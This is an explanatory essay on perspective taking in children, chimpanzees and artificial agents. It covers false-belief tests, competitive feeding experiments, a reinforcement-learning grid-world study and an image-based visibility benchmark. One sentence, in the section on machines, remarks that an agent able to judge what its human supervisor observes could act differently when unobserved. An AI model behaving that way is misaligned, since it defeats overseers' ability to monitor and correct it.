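# Perspective taking in artificial agents: what the ability requires and how it has been tested

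## What perspective taking is and what it is made of

Perspective taking is the ability to work out what another agent sees, knows or believes, when this may differ from one's own view, and to act on the answer. Psychologists have studied it in children since Jean Piaget's work in the mid-twentieth century. Others have since looked for it in adults, chimpanzees and other animals, and more recently machines.

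Suppose Nora and Karl sit on opposite sides of a table with three blocks on it: a large one, a medium one and a small one. A partition hides the large block from Karl, so he sees two blocks while Nora sees all three. Karl asks Nora to pass him "the largest block". He means the medium one, because he has never seen the large one and has no reason to think it exists. If Nora goes by her own view, she will pick up the large one. To understand Karl, she has to take his perspective by considering which blocks he knows about.

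### Seeing, knowing and believing

Slight changes to the scene show how these three states differ. What Karl sees depends on where he is sitting, where he is looking and what stands in the way at that moment. If he looked behind the partition before sitting down, he still can't see the large block from his seat, but he knows about it, and "the largest block" now most likely means the large one. The right answer has changed because of what he saw earlier, even though the blocks, the partition and the words are the same. If Nora then slipped the large block into her bag while Karl was looking out of the window, he wrongly believes that it is still behind the partition.

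Knowledge can't be wrong in this way. Philosophers call it "factive" because nobody can know that the block is behind the partition unless it is there. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, argue that this difference shapes the order in which children's understanding develops. On their account, young children first keep track of what other people have or have not witnessed, which doesn't require understanding that people can be mistaken. Children grasp only from about age four that a person represents the world, and may do so wrongly or may represent a thing under one description but not another. For example, someone who watches Clark Kent enter a house knows that Superman is inside only if she knows that the two are the same man.

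### Level 1 and Level 2

Most research on visual perspective taking uses a distinction that the American psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues developed. Level 1 perspective taking is judging whether another agent can see a thing. Level 2 is judging how the thing looks, or which side it is on, from that agent's position. An agent uses Level 1 to judge that Karl can't see the large block, and Level 2 to judge that the block on Nora's left is on Karl's right or that a 6 painted on top of a block looks like a 9 from his chair.

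Level 1 requires fairly little. Flavell (1999), in *Cognitive Development*, credits young preschoolers with knowing that a person sees an object if, and only if, her eyes are open and point roughly towards it and nothing blocks the view. Level 2 requires more. *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a comparison in which Flavell's group sat opposite three-year-olds and held up a card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. The children could say which animal the experimenter saw. They did much worse when shown a picture of a turtle that was upright from one side of the table and upside down from the other, and asked how the turtle looked to the experimenter.

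Children show Level 1 perspective taking at around two years old. Moll and Tomasello (2006), in *Level I perspective-taking at 24 months of age*, had an adult come into a room in search of something. One object was in the open, and another was behind a screen where the child could see it but the adult couldn't. When the adult wanted help, the 24-month-olds handed over the object behind the screen, but the 18-month-olds did not. The skill is still unreliable at 24 months. Moll and Kadipasaoglu (2013) point out in *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* that children under three fail to hide an object from an adult by putting a barrier between the adult and the object.

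Children are usually said to reach Level 2 at four to five years, but the age varies greatly with the task. Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains and asked how it looked to an observer placed elsewhere. *Picturing perspectives* reports that children up to nine or ten often picked their own view instead. This is the standard example of an egocentric error, which means answering from one's own view when asked about someone else's. In *How does it look?* (Moll and Meltzoff, 2011), an adult looked at objects through a colour filter, and children of 36 months could already tell how an object looked to her. A filter changes an object's colour but not its left and right, so the child doesn't have to rotate a scene mentally. That probably explains much of the gap between three years and nine, and it is a reason to be careful about claiming that a child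 or a machine simply "has" Level 2.

### Egocentric and allocentric coding

Level 2 perspective taking is partly about position, so it matters how an agent records where things are. Egocentric coding gives positions relative to the perceiver's own body. For Nora, the small block is "to my left, within reach", and this description changes if she turns her chair, even though the block hasn't moved. Allocentric coding gives positions relative to a fixed outside frame, such as a map. For example, the small block is at the window end of the table, whoever is looking. Nora and Karl can share one allocentric description, but left and right, and near and far, are swapped between their egocentric descriptions. To take Karl's view, Nora has to convert her egocentric description into his, either directly or through the shared frame.

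In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) note that animals perceive the world egocentrically and that brain structures such as the hippocampus convert this view into an allocentric code. They suggest that perspective taking may be one use of this conversion, since it requires setting aside one's own input and attending to how the other agent and the objects are positioned relative to each other.

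Describing where something is relative to a person need not involve that person's mind. Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013), in *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, observe that a book can be in front and to the left of a chair just as it can of a person, and that a person who shuts her eyes loses her visual perspective but keeps her spatial one. So an agent could correctly say which block is on Karl's left without attributing any experience to Karl, and its answer alone would not show whether it had done so.

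### The false-belief test

Researchers mostly use the false-belief test to find out whether a subject understands belief. It checks whether the subject expects an agent to act on an outdated belief. In the classic version, from 1983, a child hears about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes off to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The correct answer is the cupboard. Experimenters usually add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, to distinguish a child who misjudges what Maxi believes from one who hasn't followed the story.

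The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If nobody had moved the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without considering what Maxi believes.

Flavell describes another version, with a candy box. A child says that it contains candy, looks inside and finds crayons. The child is then asked what another child, who hasn't looked, will think is in it. Five-year-olds say candy, but three-year-olds tend to say crayons, and will even claim that they had expected crayons from the start.

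The chance level is the score that guessing alone would produce. It is 50% when a subject chooses between two places, and it was 25% when Ding and colleagues had children choose among four pictures. A score below chance points to a consistent error. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 false-belief studies and found that children go from below chance to above it during the preschool years. The younger children tend to name the drawer, where the chocolate is. Some psychologists attribute this error to memory or to the difficulty of holding back an obvious answer, but the same shift with age appeared across many variants of the task, including simplified ones. Wellman and colleagues take it as evidence of a real change in what children understand.

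Passing this test has become the usual marker of theory of mind, the wider ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to others. Perspective taking is the part concerned with what others see, know and believe. Nora can take Karl's perspective on the table without knowing why he wants a block. Understanding what others see seems related to understanding what they believe. Three-year-olds tend to fail both Level 2 tests and false-belief tests, four- and five-year-olds tend to pass both, and Flavell cites some evidence that the same children do well on each.

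These terms are less settled than this makes them sound. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to get a panel of specialists to agree on a vocabulary, in which no definition won unanimous support. The panel preferred "mentalizing" for the general ability and wanted to keep "theory of mind" for the use of everyday psychological knowledge to think about minds. 82.5% favoured defining perspective taking as representing other people's mental states "by adopting their perspective". The requirement to adopt a perspective is demanding. A program that traces a line from Karl's eyes to a block and checks for obstacles does not obviously do this, yet it would meet the panel's definition of Level 1, which only requires determining whether something is in another person's sight.

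### Five working parts

Passing Karl the right block involves five tasks, and any of them can fail even when the others succeed.

Nora has to work out what Karl can see. If she overlooks the partition, or doesn't realise that it blocks part of his view, she assumes he can see all three blocks and passes him the large one.

She may know which two blocks Karl can see and still misjudge how they look from his side. If he asks for "the block on the left", for example, she may give him the one on her own left.

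Perspective taking also requires keeping the two views apart, which is called self-other separation. Nora may know that Karl sees only two blocks, and say so if asked, but still reach for the large block because it is right in front of her. Karl's view can also interfere with Nora's. If someone asks her how many blocks *she* sees, she is slower to answer "three" because Karl sees two. Psychologists call this altercentric interference. An experiment by Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012) suggests that keeping views apart is a separate difficulty. According to Ding and colleagues, three-year-olds in that experiment were right on 71% of trials when they only had to choose an object according to how an adult saw it through a colour filter, but on 44%, no better than chance, when they had to compare the adult's view with their own. Children of four and a half were right on 79% and 74%.

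Nora needs to track what Karl has seen over time if he looked behind the partition earlier. If she considers only what he can see now, she will pass him the medium block even though she watched him inspect the large one. Tracking over time requires memory, but small children can find it easier than judging what someone can see at the moment. Moll and Kadipasaoglu describe a study in which two-year-olds played with an adult and then met a new toy. The children understood that the toy was new to the adult if she had left the room in the meantime, but acted as though she knew it if she had stayed in the room with a barrier blocking her view.

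Finally, Nora has to use what she knows about Karl's view to interpret his words. She could know exactly what he sees and keep it separate from her own view, yet still fail to do this. When he says "largest," she has to compare only the two blocks he can see, out of the three she can see. The Director Task tests this step by having a subject follow the requests of a person who cannot see some of the objects.

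The five parts need not be five separate mechanisms in the head. Ding and colleagues warn that differences in scores show that tasks make different demands, but do not by themselves reveal what produces the answers. Several of these failures also produce the same behaviour, which is a more practical problem for anyone designing a test. Nora passes the large block if she misses the partition, if her own view overrides Karl's, or if she never connects Karl's view with his request. Success is also ambiguous, because Nora could pass the right block every time by ignoring whatever stands next to a partition, without considering Karl at all. A learned link of this kind, from visible cues to the right response, is a behaviour rule.

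### The machines

Behaviour rules are a particular worry with artificial agents because of how these agents learn. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, over many examples or attempts, until its outputs score better. This process doesn't favour understanding Karl over using a shortcut that gets the same score. The difference may show only in tests of generalisation, the ability to perform well in situations unlike those in training.

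Researchers have worked with four main kinds of agent. One is the reinforcement-learning agent, which receives a number called a reward after acting and learns by trial and error to make its total reward over time as large as possible. Many such agents live in grid worlds, simulated boards on which they move from square to square. These worlds are crude, but the experimenter can control exactly what each agent sees. Labash and colleagues based their grid world on competitive feeding, an animal test in which a subordinate chooses food according to what a dominant rival has seen.

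Robots have to work out lines of sight in real rooms. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2008, the date of a conference paper on geometric tools for perspective taking between humans and robots that is cited in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers mostly test language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, with written stories like the one about Maxi. Vision-language models take images along with text and answer in text, so researchers can show them a scene instead of describing it. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) traces a recent move from stories and flat grids to three-dimensional scenes.

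Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, give a good reason for moving from stories to pictures. A story can state that Elsa saw the cat, but with a picture the model has to infer this from where her eyes point and from seeing that nothing blocks her view. Language models have also been trained on many stories like Maxi's, and can often score well through shallow associations that fail in unfamiliar situations.

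People want machines to have this ability mainly because helping and communicating depend on it. The toddlers who gave the searching adult the object she couldn't see were helping, and a household robot would need the same judgement to fetch the right thing. Prunty and colleagues point out that when someone asks for "the jar on the left", the listener needs to know which jars the speaker can see and which way the speaker is facing. Deception draws on the same skills, since hiding something requires judging what the other can see, and planting a false belief requires judging what the other will conclude. An artificial agent that can work out which of its actions a human supervisor observes is better able to cooperate with that supervisor, but also to act differently when the supervisor cannot see.

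## Working out what another can see

The two conditions for seeing an object, that it lies within the field of view and that nothing opaque stands in between, are easy to write down. Suppose the agent is at position a and faces along h, an arrow of length 1. Its field of view reaches an angle f to either side of h, so f is half the full field. The agent sees a target at position t if

h · (t − a) / |t − a| ≥ cos f

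and no barrier crosses the straight line from a to t.

Here t − a is the arrow from the agent to the target, and dividing it by its length, |t − a|, leaves only its direction. The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates of two arrows and adding the results. For two arrows of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the target is straight ahead, 0 when it is directly to one side and −1 when it is directly behind. The cosine shrinks as the angle grows, so the inequality holds exactly when the angle between the heading and the direction to the target is at most f.

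Suppose an agent is at (3,3) on a grid where the first coordinate counts squares eastward and the second counts them northward. It faces west with a 180-degree field, so h is (−1,0), f is 90 degrees and cos f is 0. For food at (1,4), t − a is (−2,1), which has length √5, and the left-hand side is 2/√5, or about 0.89. That is above 0, so the agent sees the food. For food at (4,3), t − a is (1,0) and the left-hand side is −1, so the agent doesn't see it, although it is closer. The line from (3,3) to (1,4) runs through the squares (2,3) and (2,4), so a wall filling either one would hide the food at (1,4). With a 40-degree field, cos f is about 0.94, and the agent wouldn't see that food even without a wall.

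A program with a map can look up a, h and t, but a child or a chimpanzee has to estimate them from its own position. It also has to judge whether a barrier is opaque, since a window crosses the line of sight without blocking it. Experiments on Level 1 perspective taking mostly vary one of these factors and hold the rest constant.

### Infants and toddlers

Infants begin to follow other people's gaze as early as three months. This shows some sensitivity to the direction others face, but not necessarily an understanding that others see things, because looking where others look is useful even without that understanding. Tomasello (2022) makes this point about apes in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, and calls gaze following suggestive rather than definitive evidence.

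Luo and Baillargeon (2007) had infants of twelve and a half months watch a woman reach repeatedly for one of two objects. When she could see the second object through a transparent screen, the infants treated her reaching as a sign that she preferred the first. When an opaque screen hid the second object from her but not from them, the infants did not infer a preference. This is sensible, because a person who sees only one object isn't choosing between two. The infants did infer a preference when she had put the second object behind the opaque screen herself.

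Opacity also matters to infants of 18 months. Karg (2015) describes an experiment by Meltzoff and Brooks in which some infants tried on an opaque blindfold and others a trick one that they could see through. A blindfolded experimenter then turned towards an object. The infants who had worn the opaque blindfold followed her "gaze" less than the others did.

These ages seem to conflict with the results of Moll and Tomasello's handing task, which children pass at 24 months but not at 18. But the tasks require different abilities. Luo and Baillargeon inferred what infants expected from how long they looked, and the infants didn't have to act. In the handing task, a child has to work out what a searching adult can't see, connect that with what she wants, and act. Younger children may therefore judge visibility correctly but be unable to use that judgement. Looking times may also reflect something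 simpler than a judgement about seeing, but success on the handing task is harder to explain that way.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Chimpanzees follow gaze too. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that they will walk round a barrier to see what a person is looking at behind it, and that they look back at the person's face if they find nothing of interest. To test whether they understand what another animal sees, though, an experimenter needs a situation in which that understanding would change what they do.

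Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, used competition over food to test whether chimpanzees can work out what another can see. They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages on opposite sides of a third cage, with a guillotine door on each side. The experimenters first raised the doors slightly, so that each animal could look underneath and see two pieces of food in the middle cage and its rival looking too. Then they opened the doors fully. In the main condition, one piece lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. In other conditions, both pieces were in the open or both were behind barriers.

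Dominants got virtually all the food that they could both see and reach easily. A subordinate that knows this, and knows that the barrier blocks the dominant's view, should go for the hidden piece. Call reports that the eight subordinates took significantly more hidden pieces than visible ones (p < 0.01).

Hare's team gave subordinates a small head start, so that they had to choose before the dominant came in and could not just watch where it went and take the other piece. The subordinates still preferred the hidden food. A later experiment with capuchin monkeys showed why this control matters. Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003), in *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, found that subordinate capuchins took 76.3% of the hidden food and only 2.7% of the visible food when both animals entered together. With a head start, the capuchins no longer went for the hidden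 food first, so they had probably been reacting to the dominant's movements.

Even when the subordinate has a head start, a dominant staring at the visible piece from under its door might frighten the subordinate away from it. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, a sequel about what a rival has seen earlier, stress that on some trials the dominant's door was shut when the subordinate chose, and subordinates still preferred the hidden piece. Canteloup, Piraux and colleagues (2016), in *Do Tonkean macaques perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?*, describe another control, in which only the dominant could see where a piece of food was. Subordinates who could watch the dominant looking chose between the two barriers at random, so they don't seem to have been working out the food's location from the dominant's behaviour.

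Hare's team also replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one, and the preference disappeared. Call gives this result particular weight because the chimpanzees had never encountered transparent barriers while competing with each other. However, it is weaker evidence than the other controls. The ten animals may have shown no significant preference because they understood transparency, or because they found a clear barrier less attractive to feed beside than a solid one.

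### The failed replication

In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) ran eight experiments with seven adult chimpanzees in Louisiana and concluded that the feeding tests had provided no evidence of perspective taking.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also questioned how the subordinate's choice was measured. Once the rival has taken the visible piece, only the hidden one is left, so the subordinate tends to get it whichever piece it wanted at first. Its choice before the rival enters is therefore the better measure. Hare's team had recorded this too, but relied on two experimenters agreeing about which way the animal seemed to be heading, with no video to check against. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli noticed that their own chimpanzees often walked over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door, so they scored the first reach instead and had a second observer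 check it on video.

In the closest copy of the barrier test, subordinates again ended up with the hidden piece more often than the visible one (p < 0.02), but their first reaches showed no preference. The subordinate favoured the hidden food in 4 of the 19 pairs, the visible food in 8, and neither in 7. Better barriers didn't produce a significant preference, and neither did a door with a hole that let subordinates reach for food while the rival was still shut out.

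Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also tested whether subordinate chimpanzees might choose food near a barrier for reasons unrelated to seeing. Dominant chimpanzees tend to monopolise food in the open, so subordinates may get used to feeding along walls and next to objects. A barrier would then attract them whether or not it hid anything. The experimenters turned the barrier sideways, so that it stood beside the food and blocked nobody's view. In this condition, the subordinate favoured the food by the barrier in 10 of the 14 pairs that showed a preference, compared with 9 of 14 when the barrier hid the food.

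That seems to count against perspective taking, but it isn't strong support for the alternative. The preference for the sideways barrier narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) and didn't reappear when Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the experiment. In the last experiment, with only one piece of food, subordinates took about as long to pick it up whether it was hidden, behind clear plastic, beside a barrier or in the open. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli accept that neither account explains their data well. They also had only six subordinates, so they could easily have missed a modest preference. One of their observations is some evidence for perspective taking. When paired with an aggressive rival, a chimpanzee named Brandy would watch the rival through the door and seemed to reach for food when it looked away. They couldn't count how often she did this because of the camera angle.

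Bräuer, Call and Tomasello replied in 2007 that the outcome depends on the space in which the animals compete. The Louisiana arena measured 2.6 by 1.8 metres, compared with 3 by 3 in the original study. The two pieces of food were also closer together, at 1.25 metres apart, because a preprint of the original study had given the wrong distance. In a tight space, a subordinate may do well enough by grabbing whatever it can. This fits the Louisiana results, since subordinates there got both pieces on 18% of trials. When Bräuer and her colleagues used a more suitable layout, a new group of subordinates did go for the hidden food.

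Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had argued against blaming the distance, because Hare's chimpanzees had shown the same effects with food only 50 centimetres apart. But in that test, a wall made the hidden piece physically easier for the subordinate to get as well as harder for the rival to see. The reply about space seems reasonable, though two of its three authors had also worked on the original study. Canteloup's team provides some independent support from Tonkean macaques. Subordinate monkeys moved towards hidden food even with a head start, although the researchers don't entirely rule out that the monkeys were reading behaviour.

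### Hiding from a human

Another way to answer the objection that chimpanzees simply like barriers is to test whether they will hide themselves. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, had eight chimpanzees compete with a person sitting in a clear plastic booth, with a dish of banana on either side of him. The chimpanzee started opposite him, drinking juice from a tube, and had to go round to one side to reach a dish. If he was competing for that dish, he pulled it away.

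When the man turned his face and chest towards one dish, the chimpanzees went for the other on about 80% of the trials in which they approached either dish. When he pointed his face at one dish and his chest at the other, they avoided the dish his face was pointing at on 67%. This effect is smaller but still important, because his arms were better placed to remove the food they chose.

In the remaining tests the man stared straight ahead, and the researchers used barriers to vary what he could see. When one barrier was opaque and the other transparent, the chimpanzees approached behind the opaque one on 71% of trials, but the preference was not significant for the group. Two chimpanzees always chose the transparent side, even when the man had left the room. When the researchers excluded those two, the other six preferred the opaque barrier.

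The best-designed comparison gave chimpanzees a choice between one solid barrier and two half-sized ones with a gap between them. The total area was the same, so chimpanzees that simply liked barriers should have had no preference. The rule "go where I can't see his face" wouldn't favor either side, because a chimpanzee could keep the observer's face out of sight on both. Only the solid barrier hid the chimpanzee from the observer, and the chimpanzees chose it on 77% of trials.

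They didn't appear to learn this during the experiment. In each condition, between five and seven of the eight hid on their first approach, and they hid no more often at the end of a session than at the beginning. Some also moved one to three metres away from the food before circling back to it out of the man's sight. They took these detours on about 15% of trials in the first two tests, and never when he was absent or when the barriers already hid their departure. Hare's team suggests that they may have been trying to conceal that they were hiding. The data don't require that interpretation, but a simple attraction to barriers doesn't easily explain the detours. It remains open whether a more elaborate behaviour rule could.

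Tomasello describes follow-up work in which chimpanzees also preferred a silent route to a noisy one when a distracted human might hear them. But chimpanzees don't always take account of what others can hear. In an experiment by Bräuer's group, subordinate chimpanzees were no less likely to reach for food when an experimenter had hidden it noisily within earshot of a dominant chimpanzee.

### Why competition worked when begging did not

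Before 2000, most laboratory evidence suggested that chimpanzees do not understand what others can see. In 1996 Povinelli and Eddy let chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees chose correctly when one person faced them and the other faced away. They chose at random when one person had a bucket over his head, or when one wore a blindfold over his eyes and the other wore one over his forehead. In other experiments a person looked or pointed at the container that held food, and most chimpanzees failed to use the hint.

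Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) note that almost all of the failed tests involved cooperative communication with humans, whereas many promising observations from the wild involved competition. Chimpanzees rarely share food that one animal can keep for itself, so they may not understand why a person would helpfully show them where food is. If so, their failures are weak evidence about whether they understand seeing. In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) gave chimpanzees two kinds of task, each in a cooperative and a competitive form, and the animals did better at both kinds when competing.

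In the hiding experiment, chimpanzees did well against a human opponent, so the mere presence of a human can't explain their failures in the begging tests. But competition may not be the whole explanation. The begging tests they failed depended on whether a person's eyes or head were covered, while the one they passed depended on which way the person was facing. The competitive tests used facing direction and free-standing barriers, and none covered just the eyes. Chimpanzees could be good at judging which way someone is facing and whether a barrier is in the way, and still understand little about what eyes do.

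### What a line of sight leaves out

A subordinate chimpanzee needs to know only whether a dominant can see each piece of food. Call argues that chimpanzees could have a notion of seeing, and use it to solve new problems, without any insight into what seeing is like for the other animal. Some knowledge of another's view falls between knowing whether it sees something and knowing what seeing is like for it. MacLean and Hare (2012) point out that a chimpanzee may know that a groupmate sees the same troop of red colobus monkeys as he does without knowing which part of the scene has the groupmate's attention.

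The formula is just as limited. It gives the agent at (3,3) the same value, 0.89, whether the food is at (1,2) or (1,4), even though for an agent facing west one of these squares is ahead to the left and the other is ahead to the right. An animal or a program could therefore use the formula to pick the safe piece of food every time without being able to tell which side of its rival the food was on.

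## Artificial agents that learn to judge what another sees

A programmer can give an agent a formula for judging what another agent sees. Labash and colleagues asked whether a neural network would learn to make this judgement by itself if its rewards depended on it. Their task is a simplified version of the competitive feeding test that Hare's team gave to chimpanzees.

Two members of the group, Aru and Vicente, had already explained why they thought competitive feeding was a good place to start in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018). They noted that deep networks had become useful models of how primates recognise objects, and attributed this to training images that resemble what animals see, a goal that brains and networks plausibly share, and plenty of brain recordings for comparison. Research on "mindreading", the word they prefer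 to theory of mind, had little of this. The classic false-belief stories didn't help, because they depend on language and self-control as well as on understanding belief. Competitive feeding at least has an obvious goal, getting food, which converts easily into reward. But Aru and Vicente acknowledged that humans don't naturally compete in this way and that it is hard to record from the brain of an awake chimpanzee, so researchers would have little to compare even a successful network with.

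### Competitive feeding on a grid

The grid world contains a subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food. Only the subordinate moves and learns. The dominant stays on its square, facing north, south, east or west, and affects the subordinate's reward only through its field of view. The subordinate gets +1000 for eating food that the dominant can't see and −1000 for eating food that it can see. The penalty stands in for the punishment that a real subordinate would risk. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points at each time step. An episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that leaves the food alone loses only 10 points.

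At the start of an episode, the dominant and the food appear on random squares within the same 5-by-5 area. The subordinate starts in the leftmost column, facing east. Both agents have a 180-degree field of view, and there are no barriers.

This makes visibility much easier to judge than it was for the chimpanzees. The dominant sees 90 degrees to either side of its heading and nothing blocks its view, so the formula reduces to comparing two numbers. A dominant at (3,3) that faces west sees food in column 3 or any column further west, whatever the row. If it faces north, only the row matters. The subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and heading with the food's position, but it never has to trace a line from one square to another.

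The network receives all this as grids of zeros and ones. A 1 marks the dominant's square in one grid, the food's square in another, and each square the subordinate can currently see in a third. The third grid lets the network tell an empty square from an unseen one. Four more numbers give the dominant's heading.

Labash and colleagues compared two ways of presenting this information. The allocentric version worked like a fixed overhead camera with north always at the top, and it included the subordinate's own position and heading. In the egocentric version, the grid was centred on the subordinate and turned with it, and the dominant's heading was given as "towards me", "the same way as me", "to my left" or "to my right". Agents also had either allocentric actions (move north, south, east or west) or egocentric ones (move forward, backward, left or right), and both kinds of agent could stay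 put. Whenever the subordinate moved, it turned to face the direction it was going.

The network itself is small. A convolutional layer scans the grids for local patterns and feeds two layers of 32 units each. After these comes a layer of 128 memory cells, known as an LSTM, which carries information from one time step to the next. The subordinate needs this memory because it can lose sight of the dominant or the food when it turns. The network then estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s:

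Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)

V(s) is the value of the situation, and A(s, a) is the advantage of a particular action. The last term is the largest advantage of any available action, so the best action has a Q-value of exactly V(s) and the others have lower ones. If V(s) is 900, moving forward has an advantage of 5 and staying put has an advantage of 2, their Q-values are 900 and 897.

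The subordinate normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Early in training it acts at random to discover what its actions lead to, and the share of random actions falls to 10% by three quarters of the way through. Training lasted 20 million steps and each episode lasts at most 100, so the subordinate played at least 200,000 episodes.

### Judging visibility without having to act

Before letting the subordinate act, Labash and colleagues tested the visibility judgement on its own. They removed the memory layer, gave the network only the opening position, and trained it with the correct answers (supervised learning) to predict whether the dominant could see the food. They then measured its accuracy on positions held out of the training set.

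The network did much better with allocentric input. It exceeded 90% accuracy after 4 epochs (passes through the training examples) and was close to perfect by 20. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83% after 20 epochs. This is what one would expect if perspective taking is one function of the brain's map-like codes.

However, the way the examples were generated may have exaggerated the difference. The right answer depends only on where the dominant is, which way it faces and where the food is. There are 25 squares for the dominant, 4 headings and 24 remaining squares for the food, which makes 2,400 arrangements. The other examples repeat these arrangements with the subordinate starting in a different row. On an allocentric map, changing that row moves only the subordinate's own square. If the split between training and test positions was random, almost every test position had near-copies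 in the training set, and the network could have scored well by memorising arrangements. On an egocentric map, the whole arrangement shifts up or down with the subordinate's row, so the network has more to learn. The allocentric score shows that the network could store or compute the right answer for these 2,400 arrangements, but not that it had learned a general rule.

### When the agent has to fetch the food

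The order reversed when the subordinate had to learn by trial and error and walk to the food. Labash and colleagues trained agents with all four combinations of egocentric or allocentric vision and actions, and tested each from every permitted starting arrangement. The agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions did best, taking the food in 93.38% of the episodes in which it should have and avoiding it in 99.3% of those in which it shouldn't have. When both vision and actions were allocentric, the figures were 78.49% and 95.89%, and allocentric vision with egocentric actions gave similar results. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions took the food in only 32.59% of the episodes in which it was safe to eat.

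The avoidance figures are less impressive than they look, because an agent that never reached the food would score 100%. An agent that can't find its way will therefore seem cautious. The best agent stands out because it also collected nearly all of the safe food.

Much of the reversal comes from the difficulty of steering. An agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions that sees food straight ahead only has to move forward, wherever it is and whichever way it faces. If the agent can only choose between north, south, east and west, the right choice depends on which way it is facing, and the egocentric input doesn't include that. In principle it could keep track of its direction in memory, since it always starts out facing east and turns to face the way it moves. But the network would have to learn to do this as well as the rest of the task, and evidently it mostly didn't. The figure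 of 32.59% is therefore very weak evidence about whether that agent could judge what the dominant saw.

Labash and colleagues similarly explain the weaker results with allocentric vision by saying that these agents have to take their own heading into account. This makes sense when the actions are egocentric, but not much sense when they are allocentric, because the agent can then go east to reach food in the east whichever way it is facing. Agents with allocentric actions may instead do worse because they have to compare two positions that both change, their own and the food's. On an egocentric grid the agent is always in the same place, so the food's position alone indicates where to go. More training might also have closed some of the gap, since the study was designed to compare how quickly the different versions learn.

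Labash and colleagues tested whether the trained agents internally represented whether the dominant could see the food. For each layer of an agent's network, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this from the layer's activity. The probes did so reliably in three of the four agents. Accuracy rose through the network, peaked around the memory layer and dropped slightly near the output.

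The rise is informative because a linear probe can only add up evidence. Food to the west of the dominant is visible if the dominant faces west and invisible if it faces east, so neither the food's position nor the dominant's heading is evidence by itself. A linear probe can recover the answer only if the network's layers first combine the two, as they did in these agents. The agents probably acted on this information, since their rewards depended on whether the dominant could see the food, but the probe doesn't prove that they did.

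### "Level 0"

Labash and colleagues don't think the subordinate agent learned to reconstruct the dominant agent's view. It only needed to know whether the food was inside that view, and it could work this out from the food's position and the dominant's position and heading.

Labash and colleagues also consider the objection that the agents had learned to transform coordinates, not to take perspectives. They reply that the mammalian brain performs such transformations too, and that these support basic perspective taking in animals. That seems fair, since anyone who judges a line of sight has to do some geometry. But in this world, a judgement about seeing can't be distinguished from a behaviour rule such as "if the dominant faces west, leave food that is west of it alone", because both lead to the same action in every possible episode. Adding a wall would reveal the difference, since food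 behind it would be safe to take but an agent following the rule would still avoid it. The software they used can simulate obstacles, but they did not include any in these experiments.

The agents also did not need to track what the dominant had seen in the past. The dominant never moves or turns, and the food stays where it is until the subordinate eats it, so whatever the dominant can see at the end of an episode it could also see at the start. The memory layer kept track of things the subordinate itself could no longer see, which is different from a chimpanzee remembering that its rival watched the food being hidden.

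The most serious limitation is that the agents were tested on the same task they had trained on. The egocentric version has 26,400 starting arrangements, so over at least 200,000 episodes the subordinate will have met a typical one at least seven times. The final test used the same arrangements. Hare's chimpanzees had no such training. They had to apply what they had learned about rivals, over years of living with other chimpanzees, to an unfamiliar set of cages.

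For this reason, Labash and colleagues say that their agents had reached only "level 0", which they define as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". The label is useful, but the amount of training perhaps matters less than the lack of evidence that the agents' skill would work in situations that differed from those they had practised. A wild chimpanzee also gets a great deal of training in its youth. Labash and colleagues say the next step would be for agents to solve Level 1 and Level 2 tasks without extensive training on those same tasks.

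### Lines of sight in images

In the grid world, the network is given every position and heading. An agent that works from images has to estimate them, and also has to judge from a flat picture whether something solid lies between two points in a three-dimensional scene. *The 3D-PC* (Linsley, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks trained on large collections of images can do this.

The researchers used a technique called Gaussian splatting to turn videos of real objects into scenes that a computer can draw from any angle, then added a green camera and a red ball to each scene. In the main task, VPT-basic, the question is whether the ball is visible from the green camera's position. In a comparison task, the question about the same pictures was whether the camera or the ball was closer to the viewer. This was a good control because a network that succeeds at one task but not the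 other can't be failing just because it doesn't detect the green camera.

People were more accurate on the visibility question (86.82%) than on depth order (74.73%), with only three seconds to look at each picture. The networks did better on depth order. Linsley and colleagues tested 327 of them, mostly by training a linear probe on the activity of a late layer. Fifteen came within the range of human accuracy on depth order, and three did better than people. On visibility, the best network got 53.82%, where guessing gives 50%.

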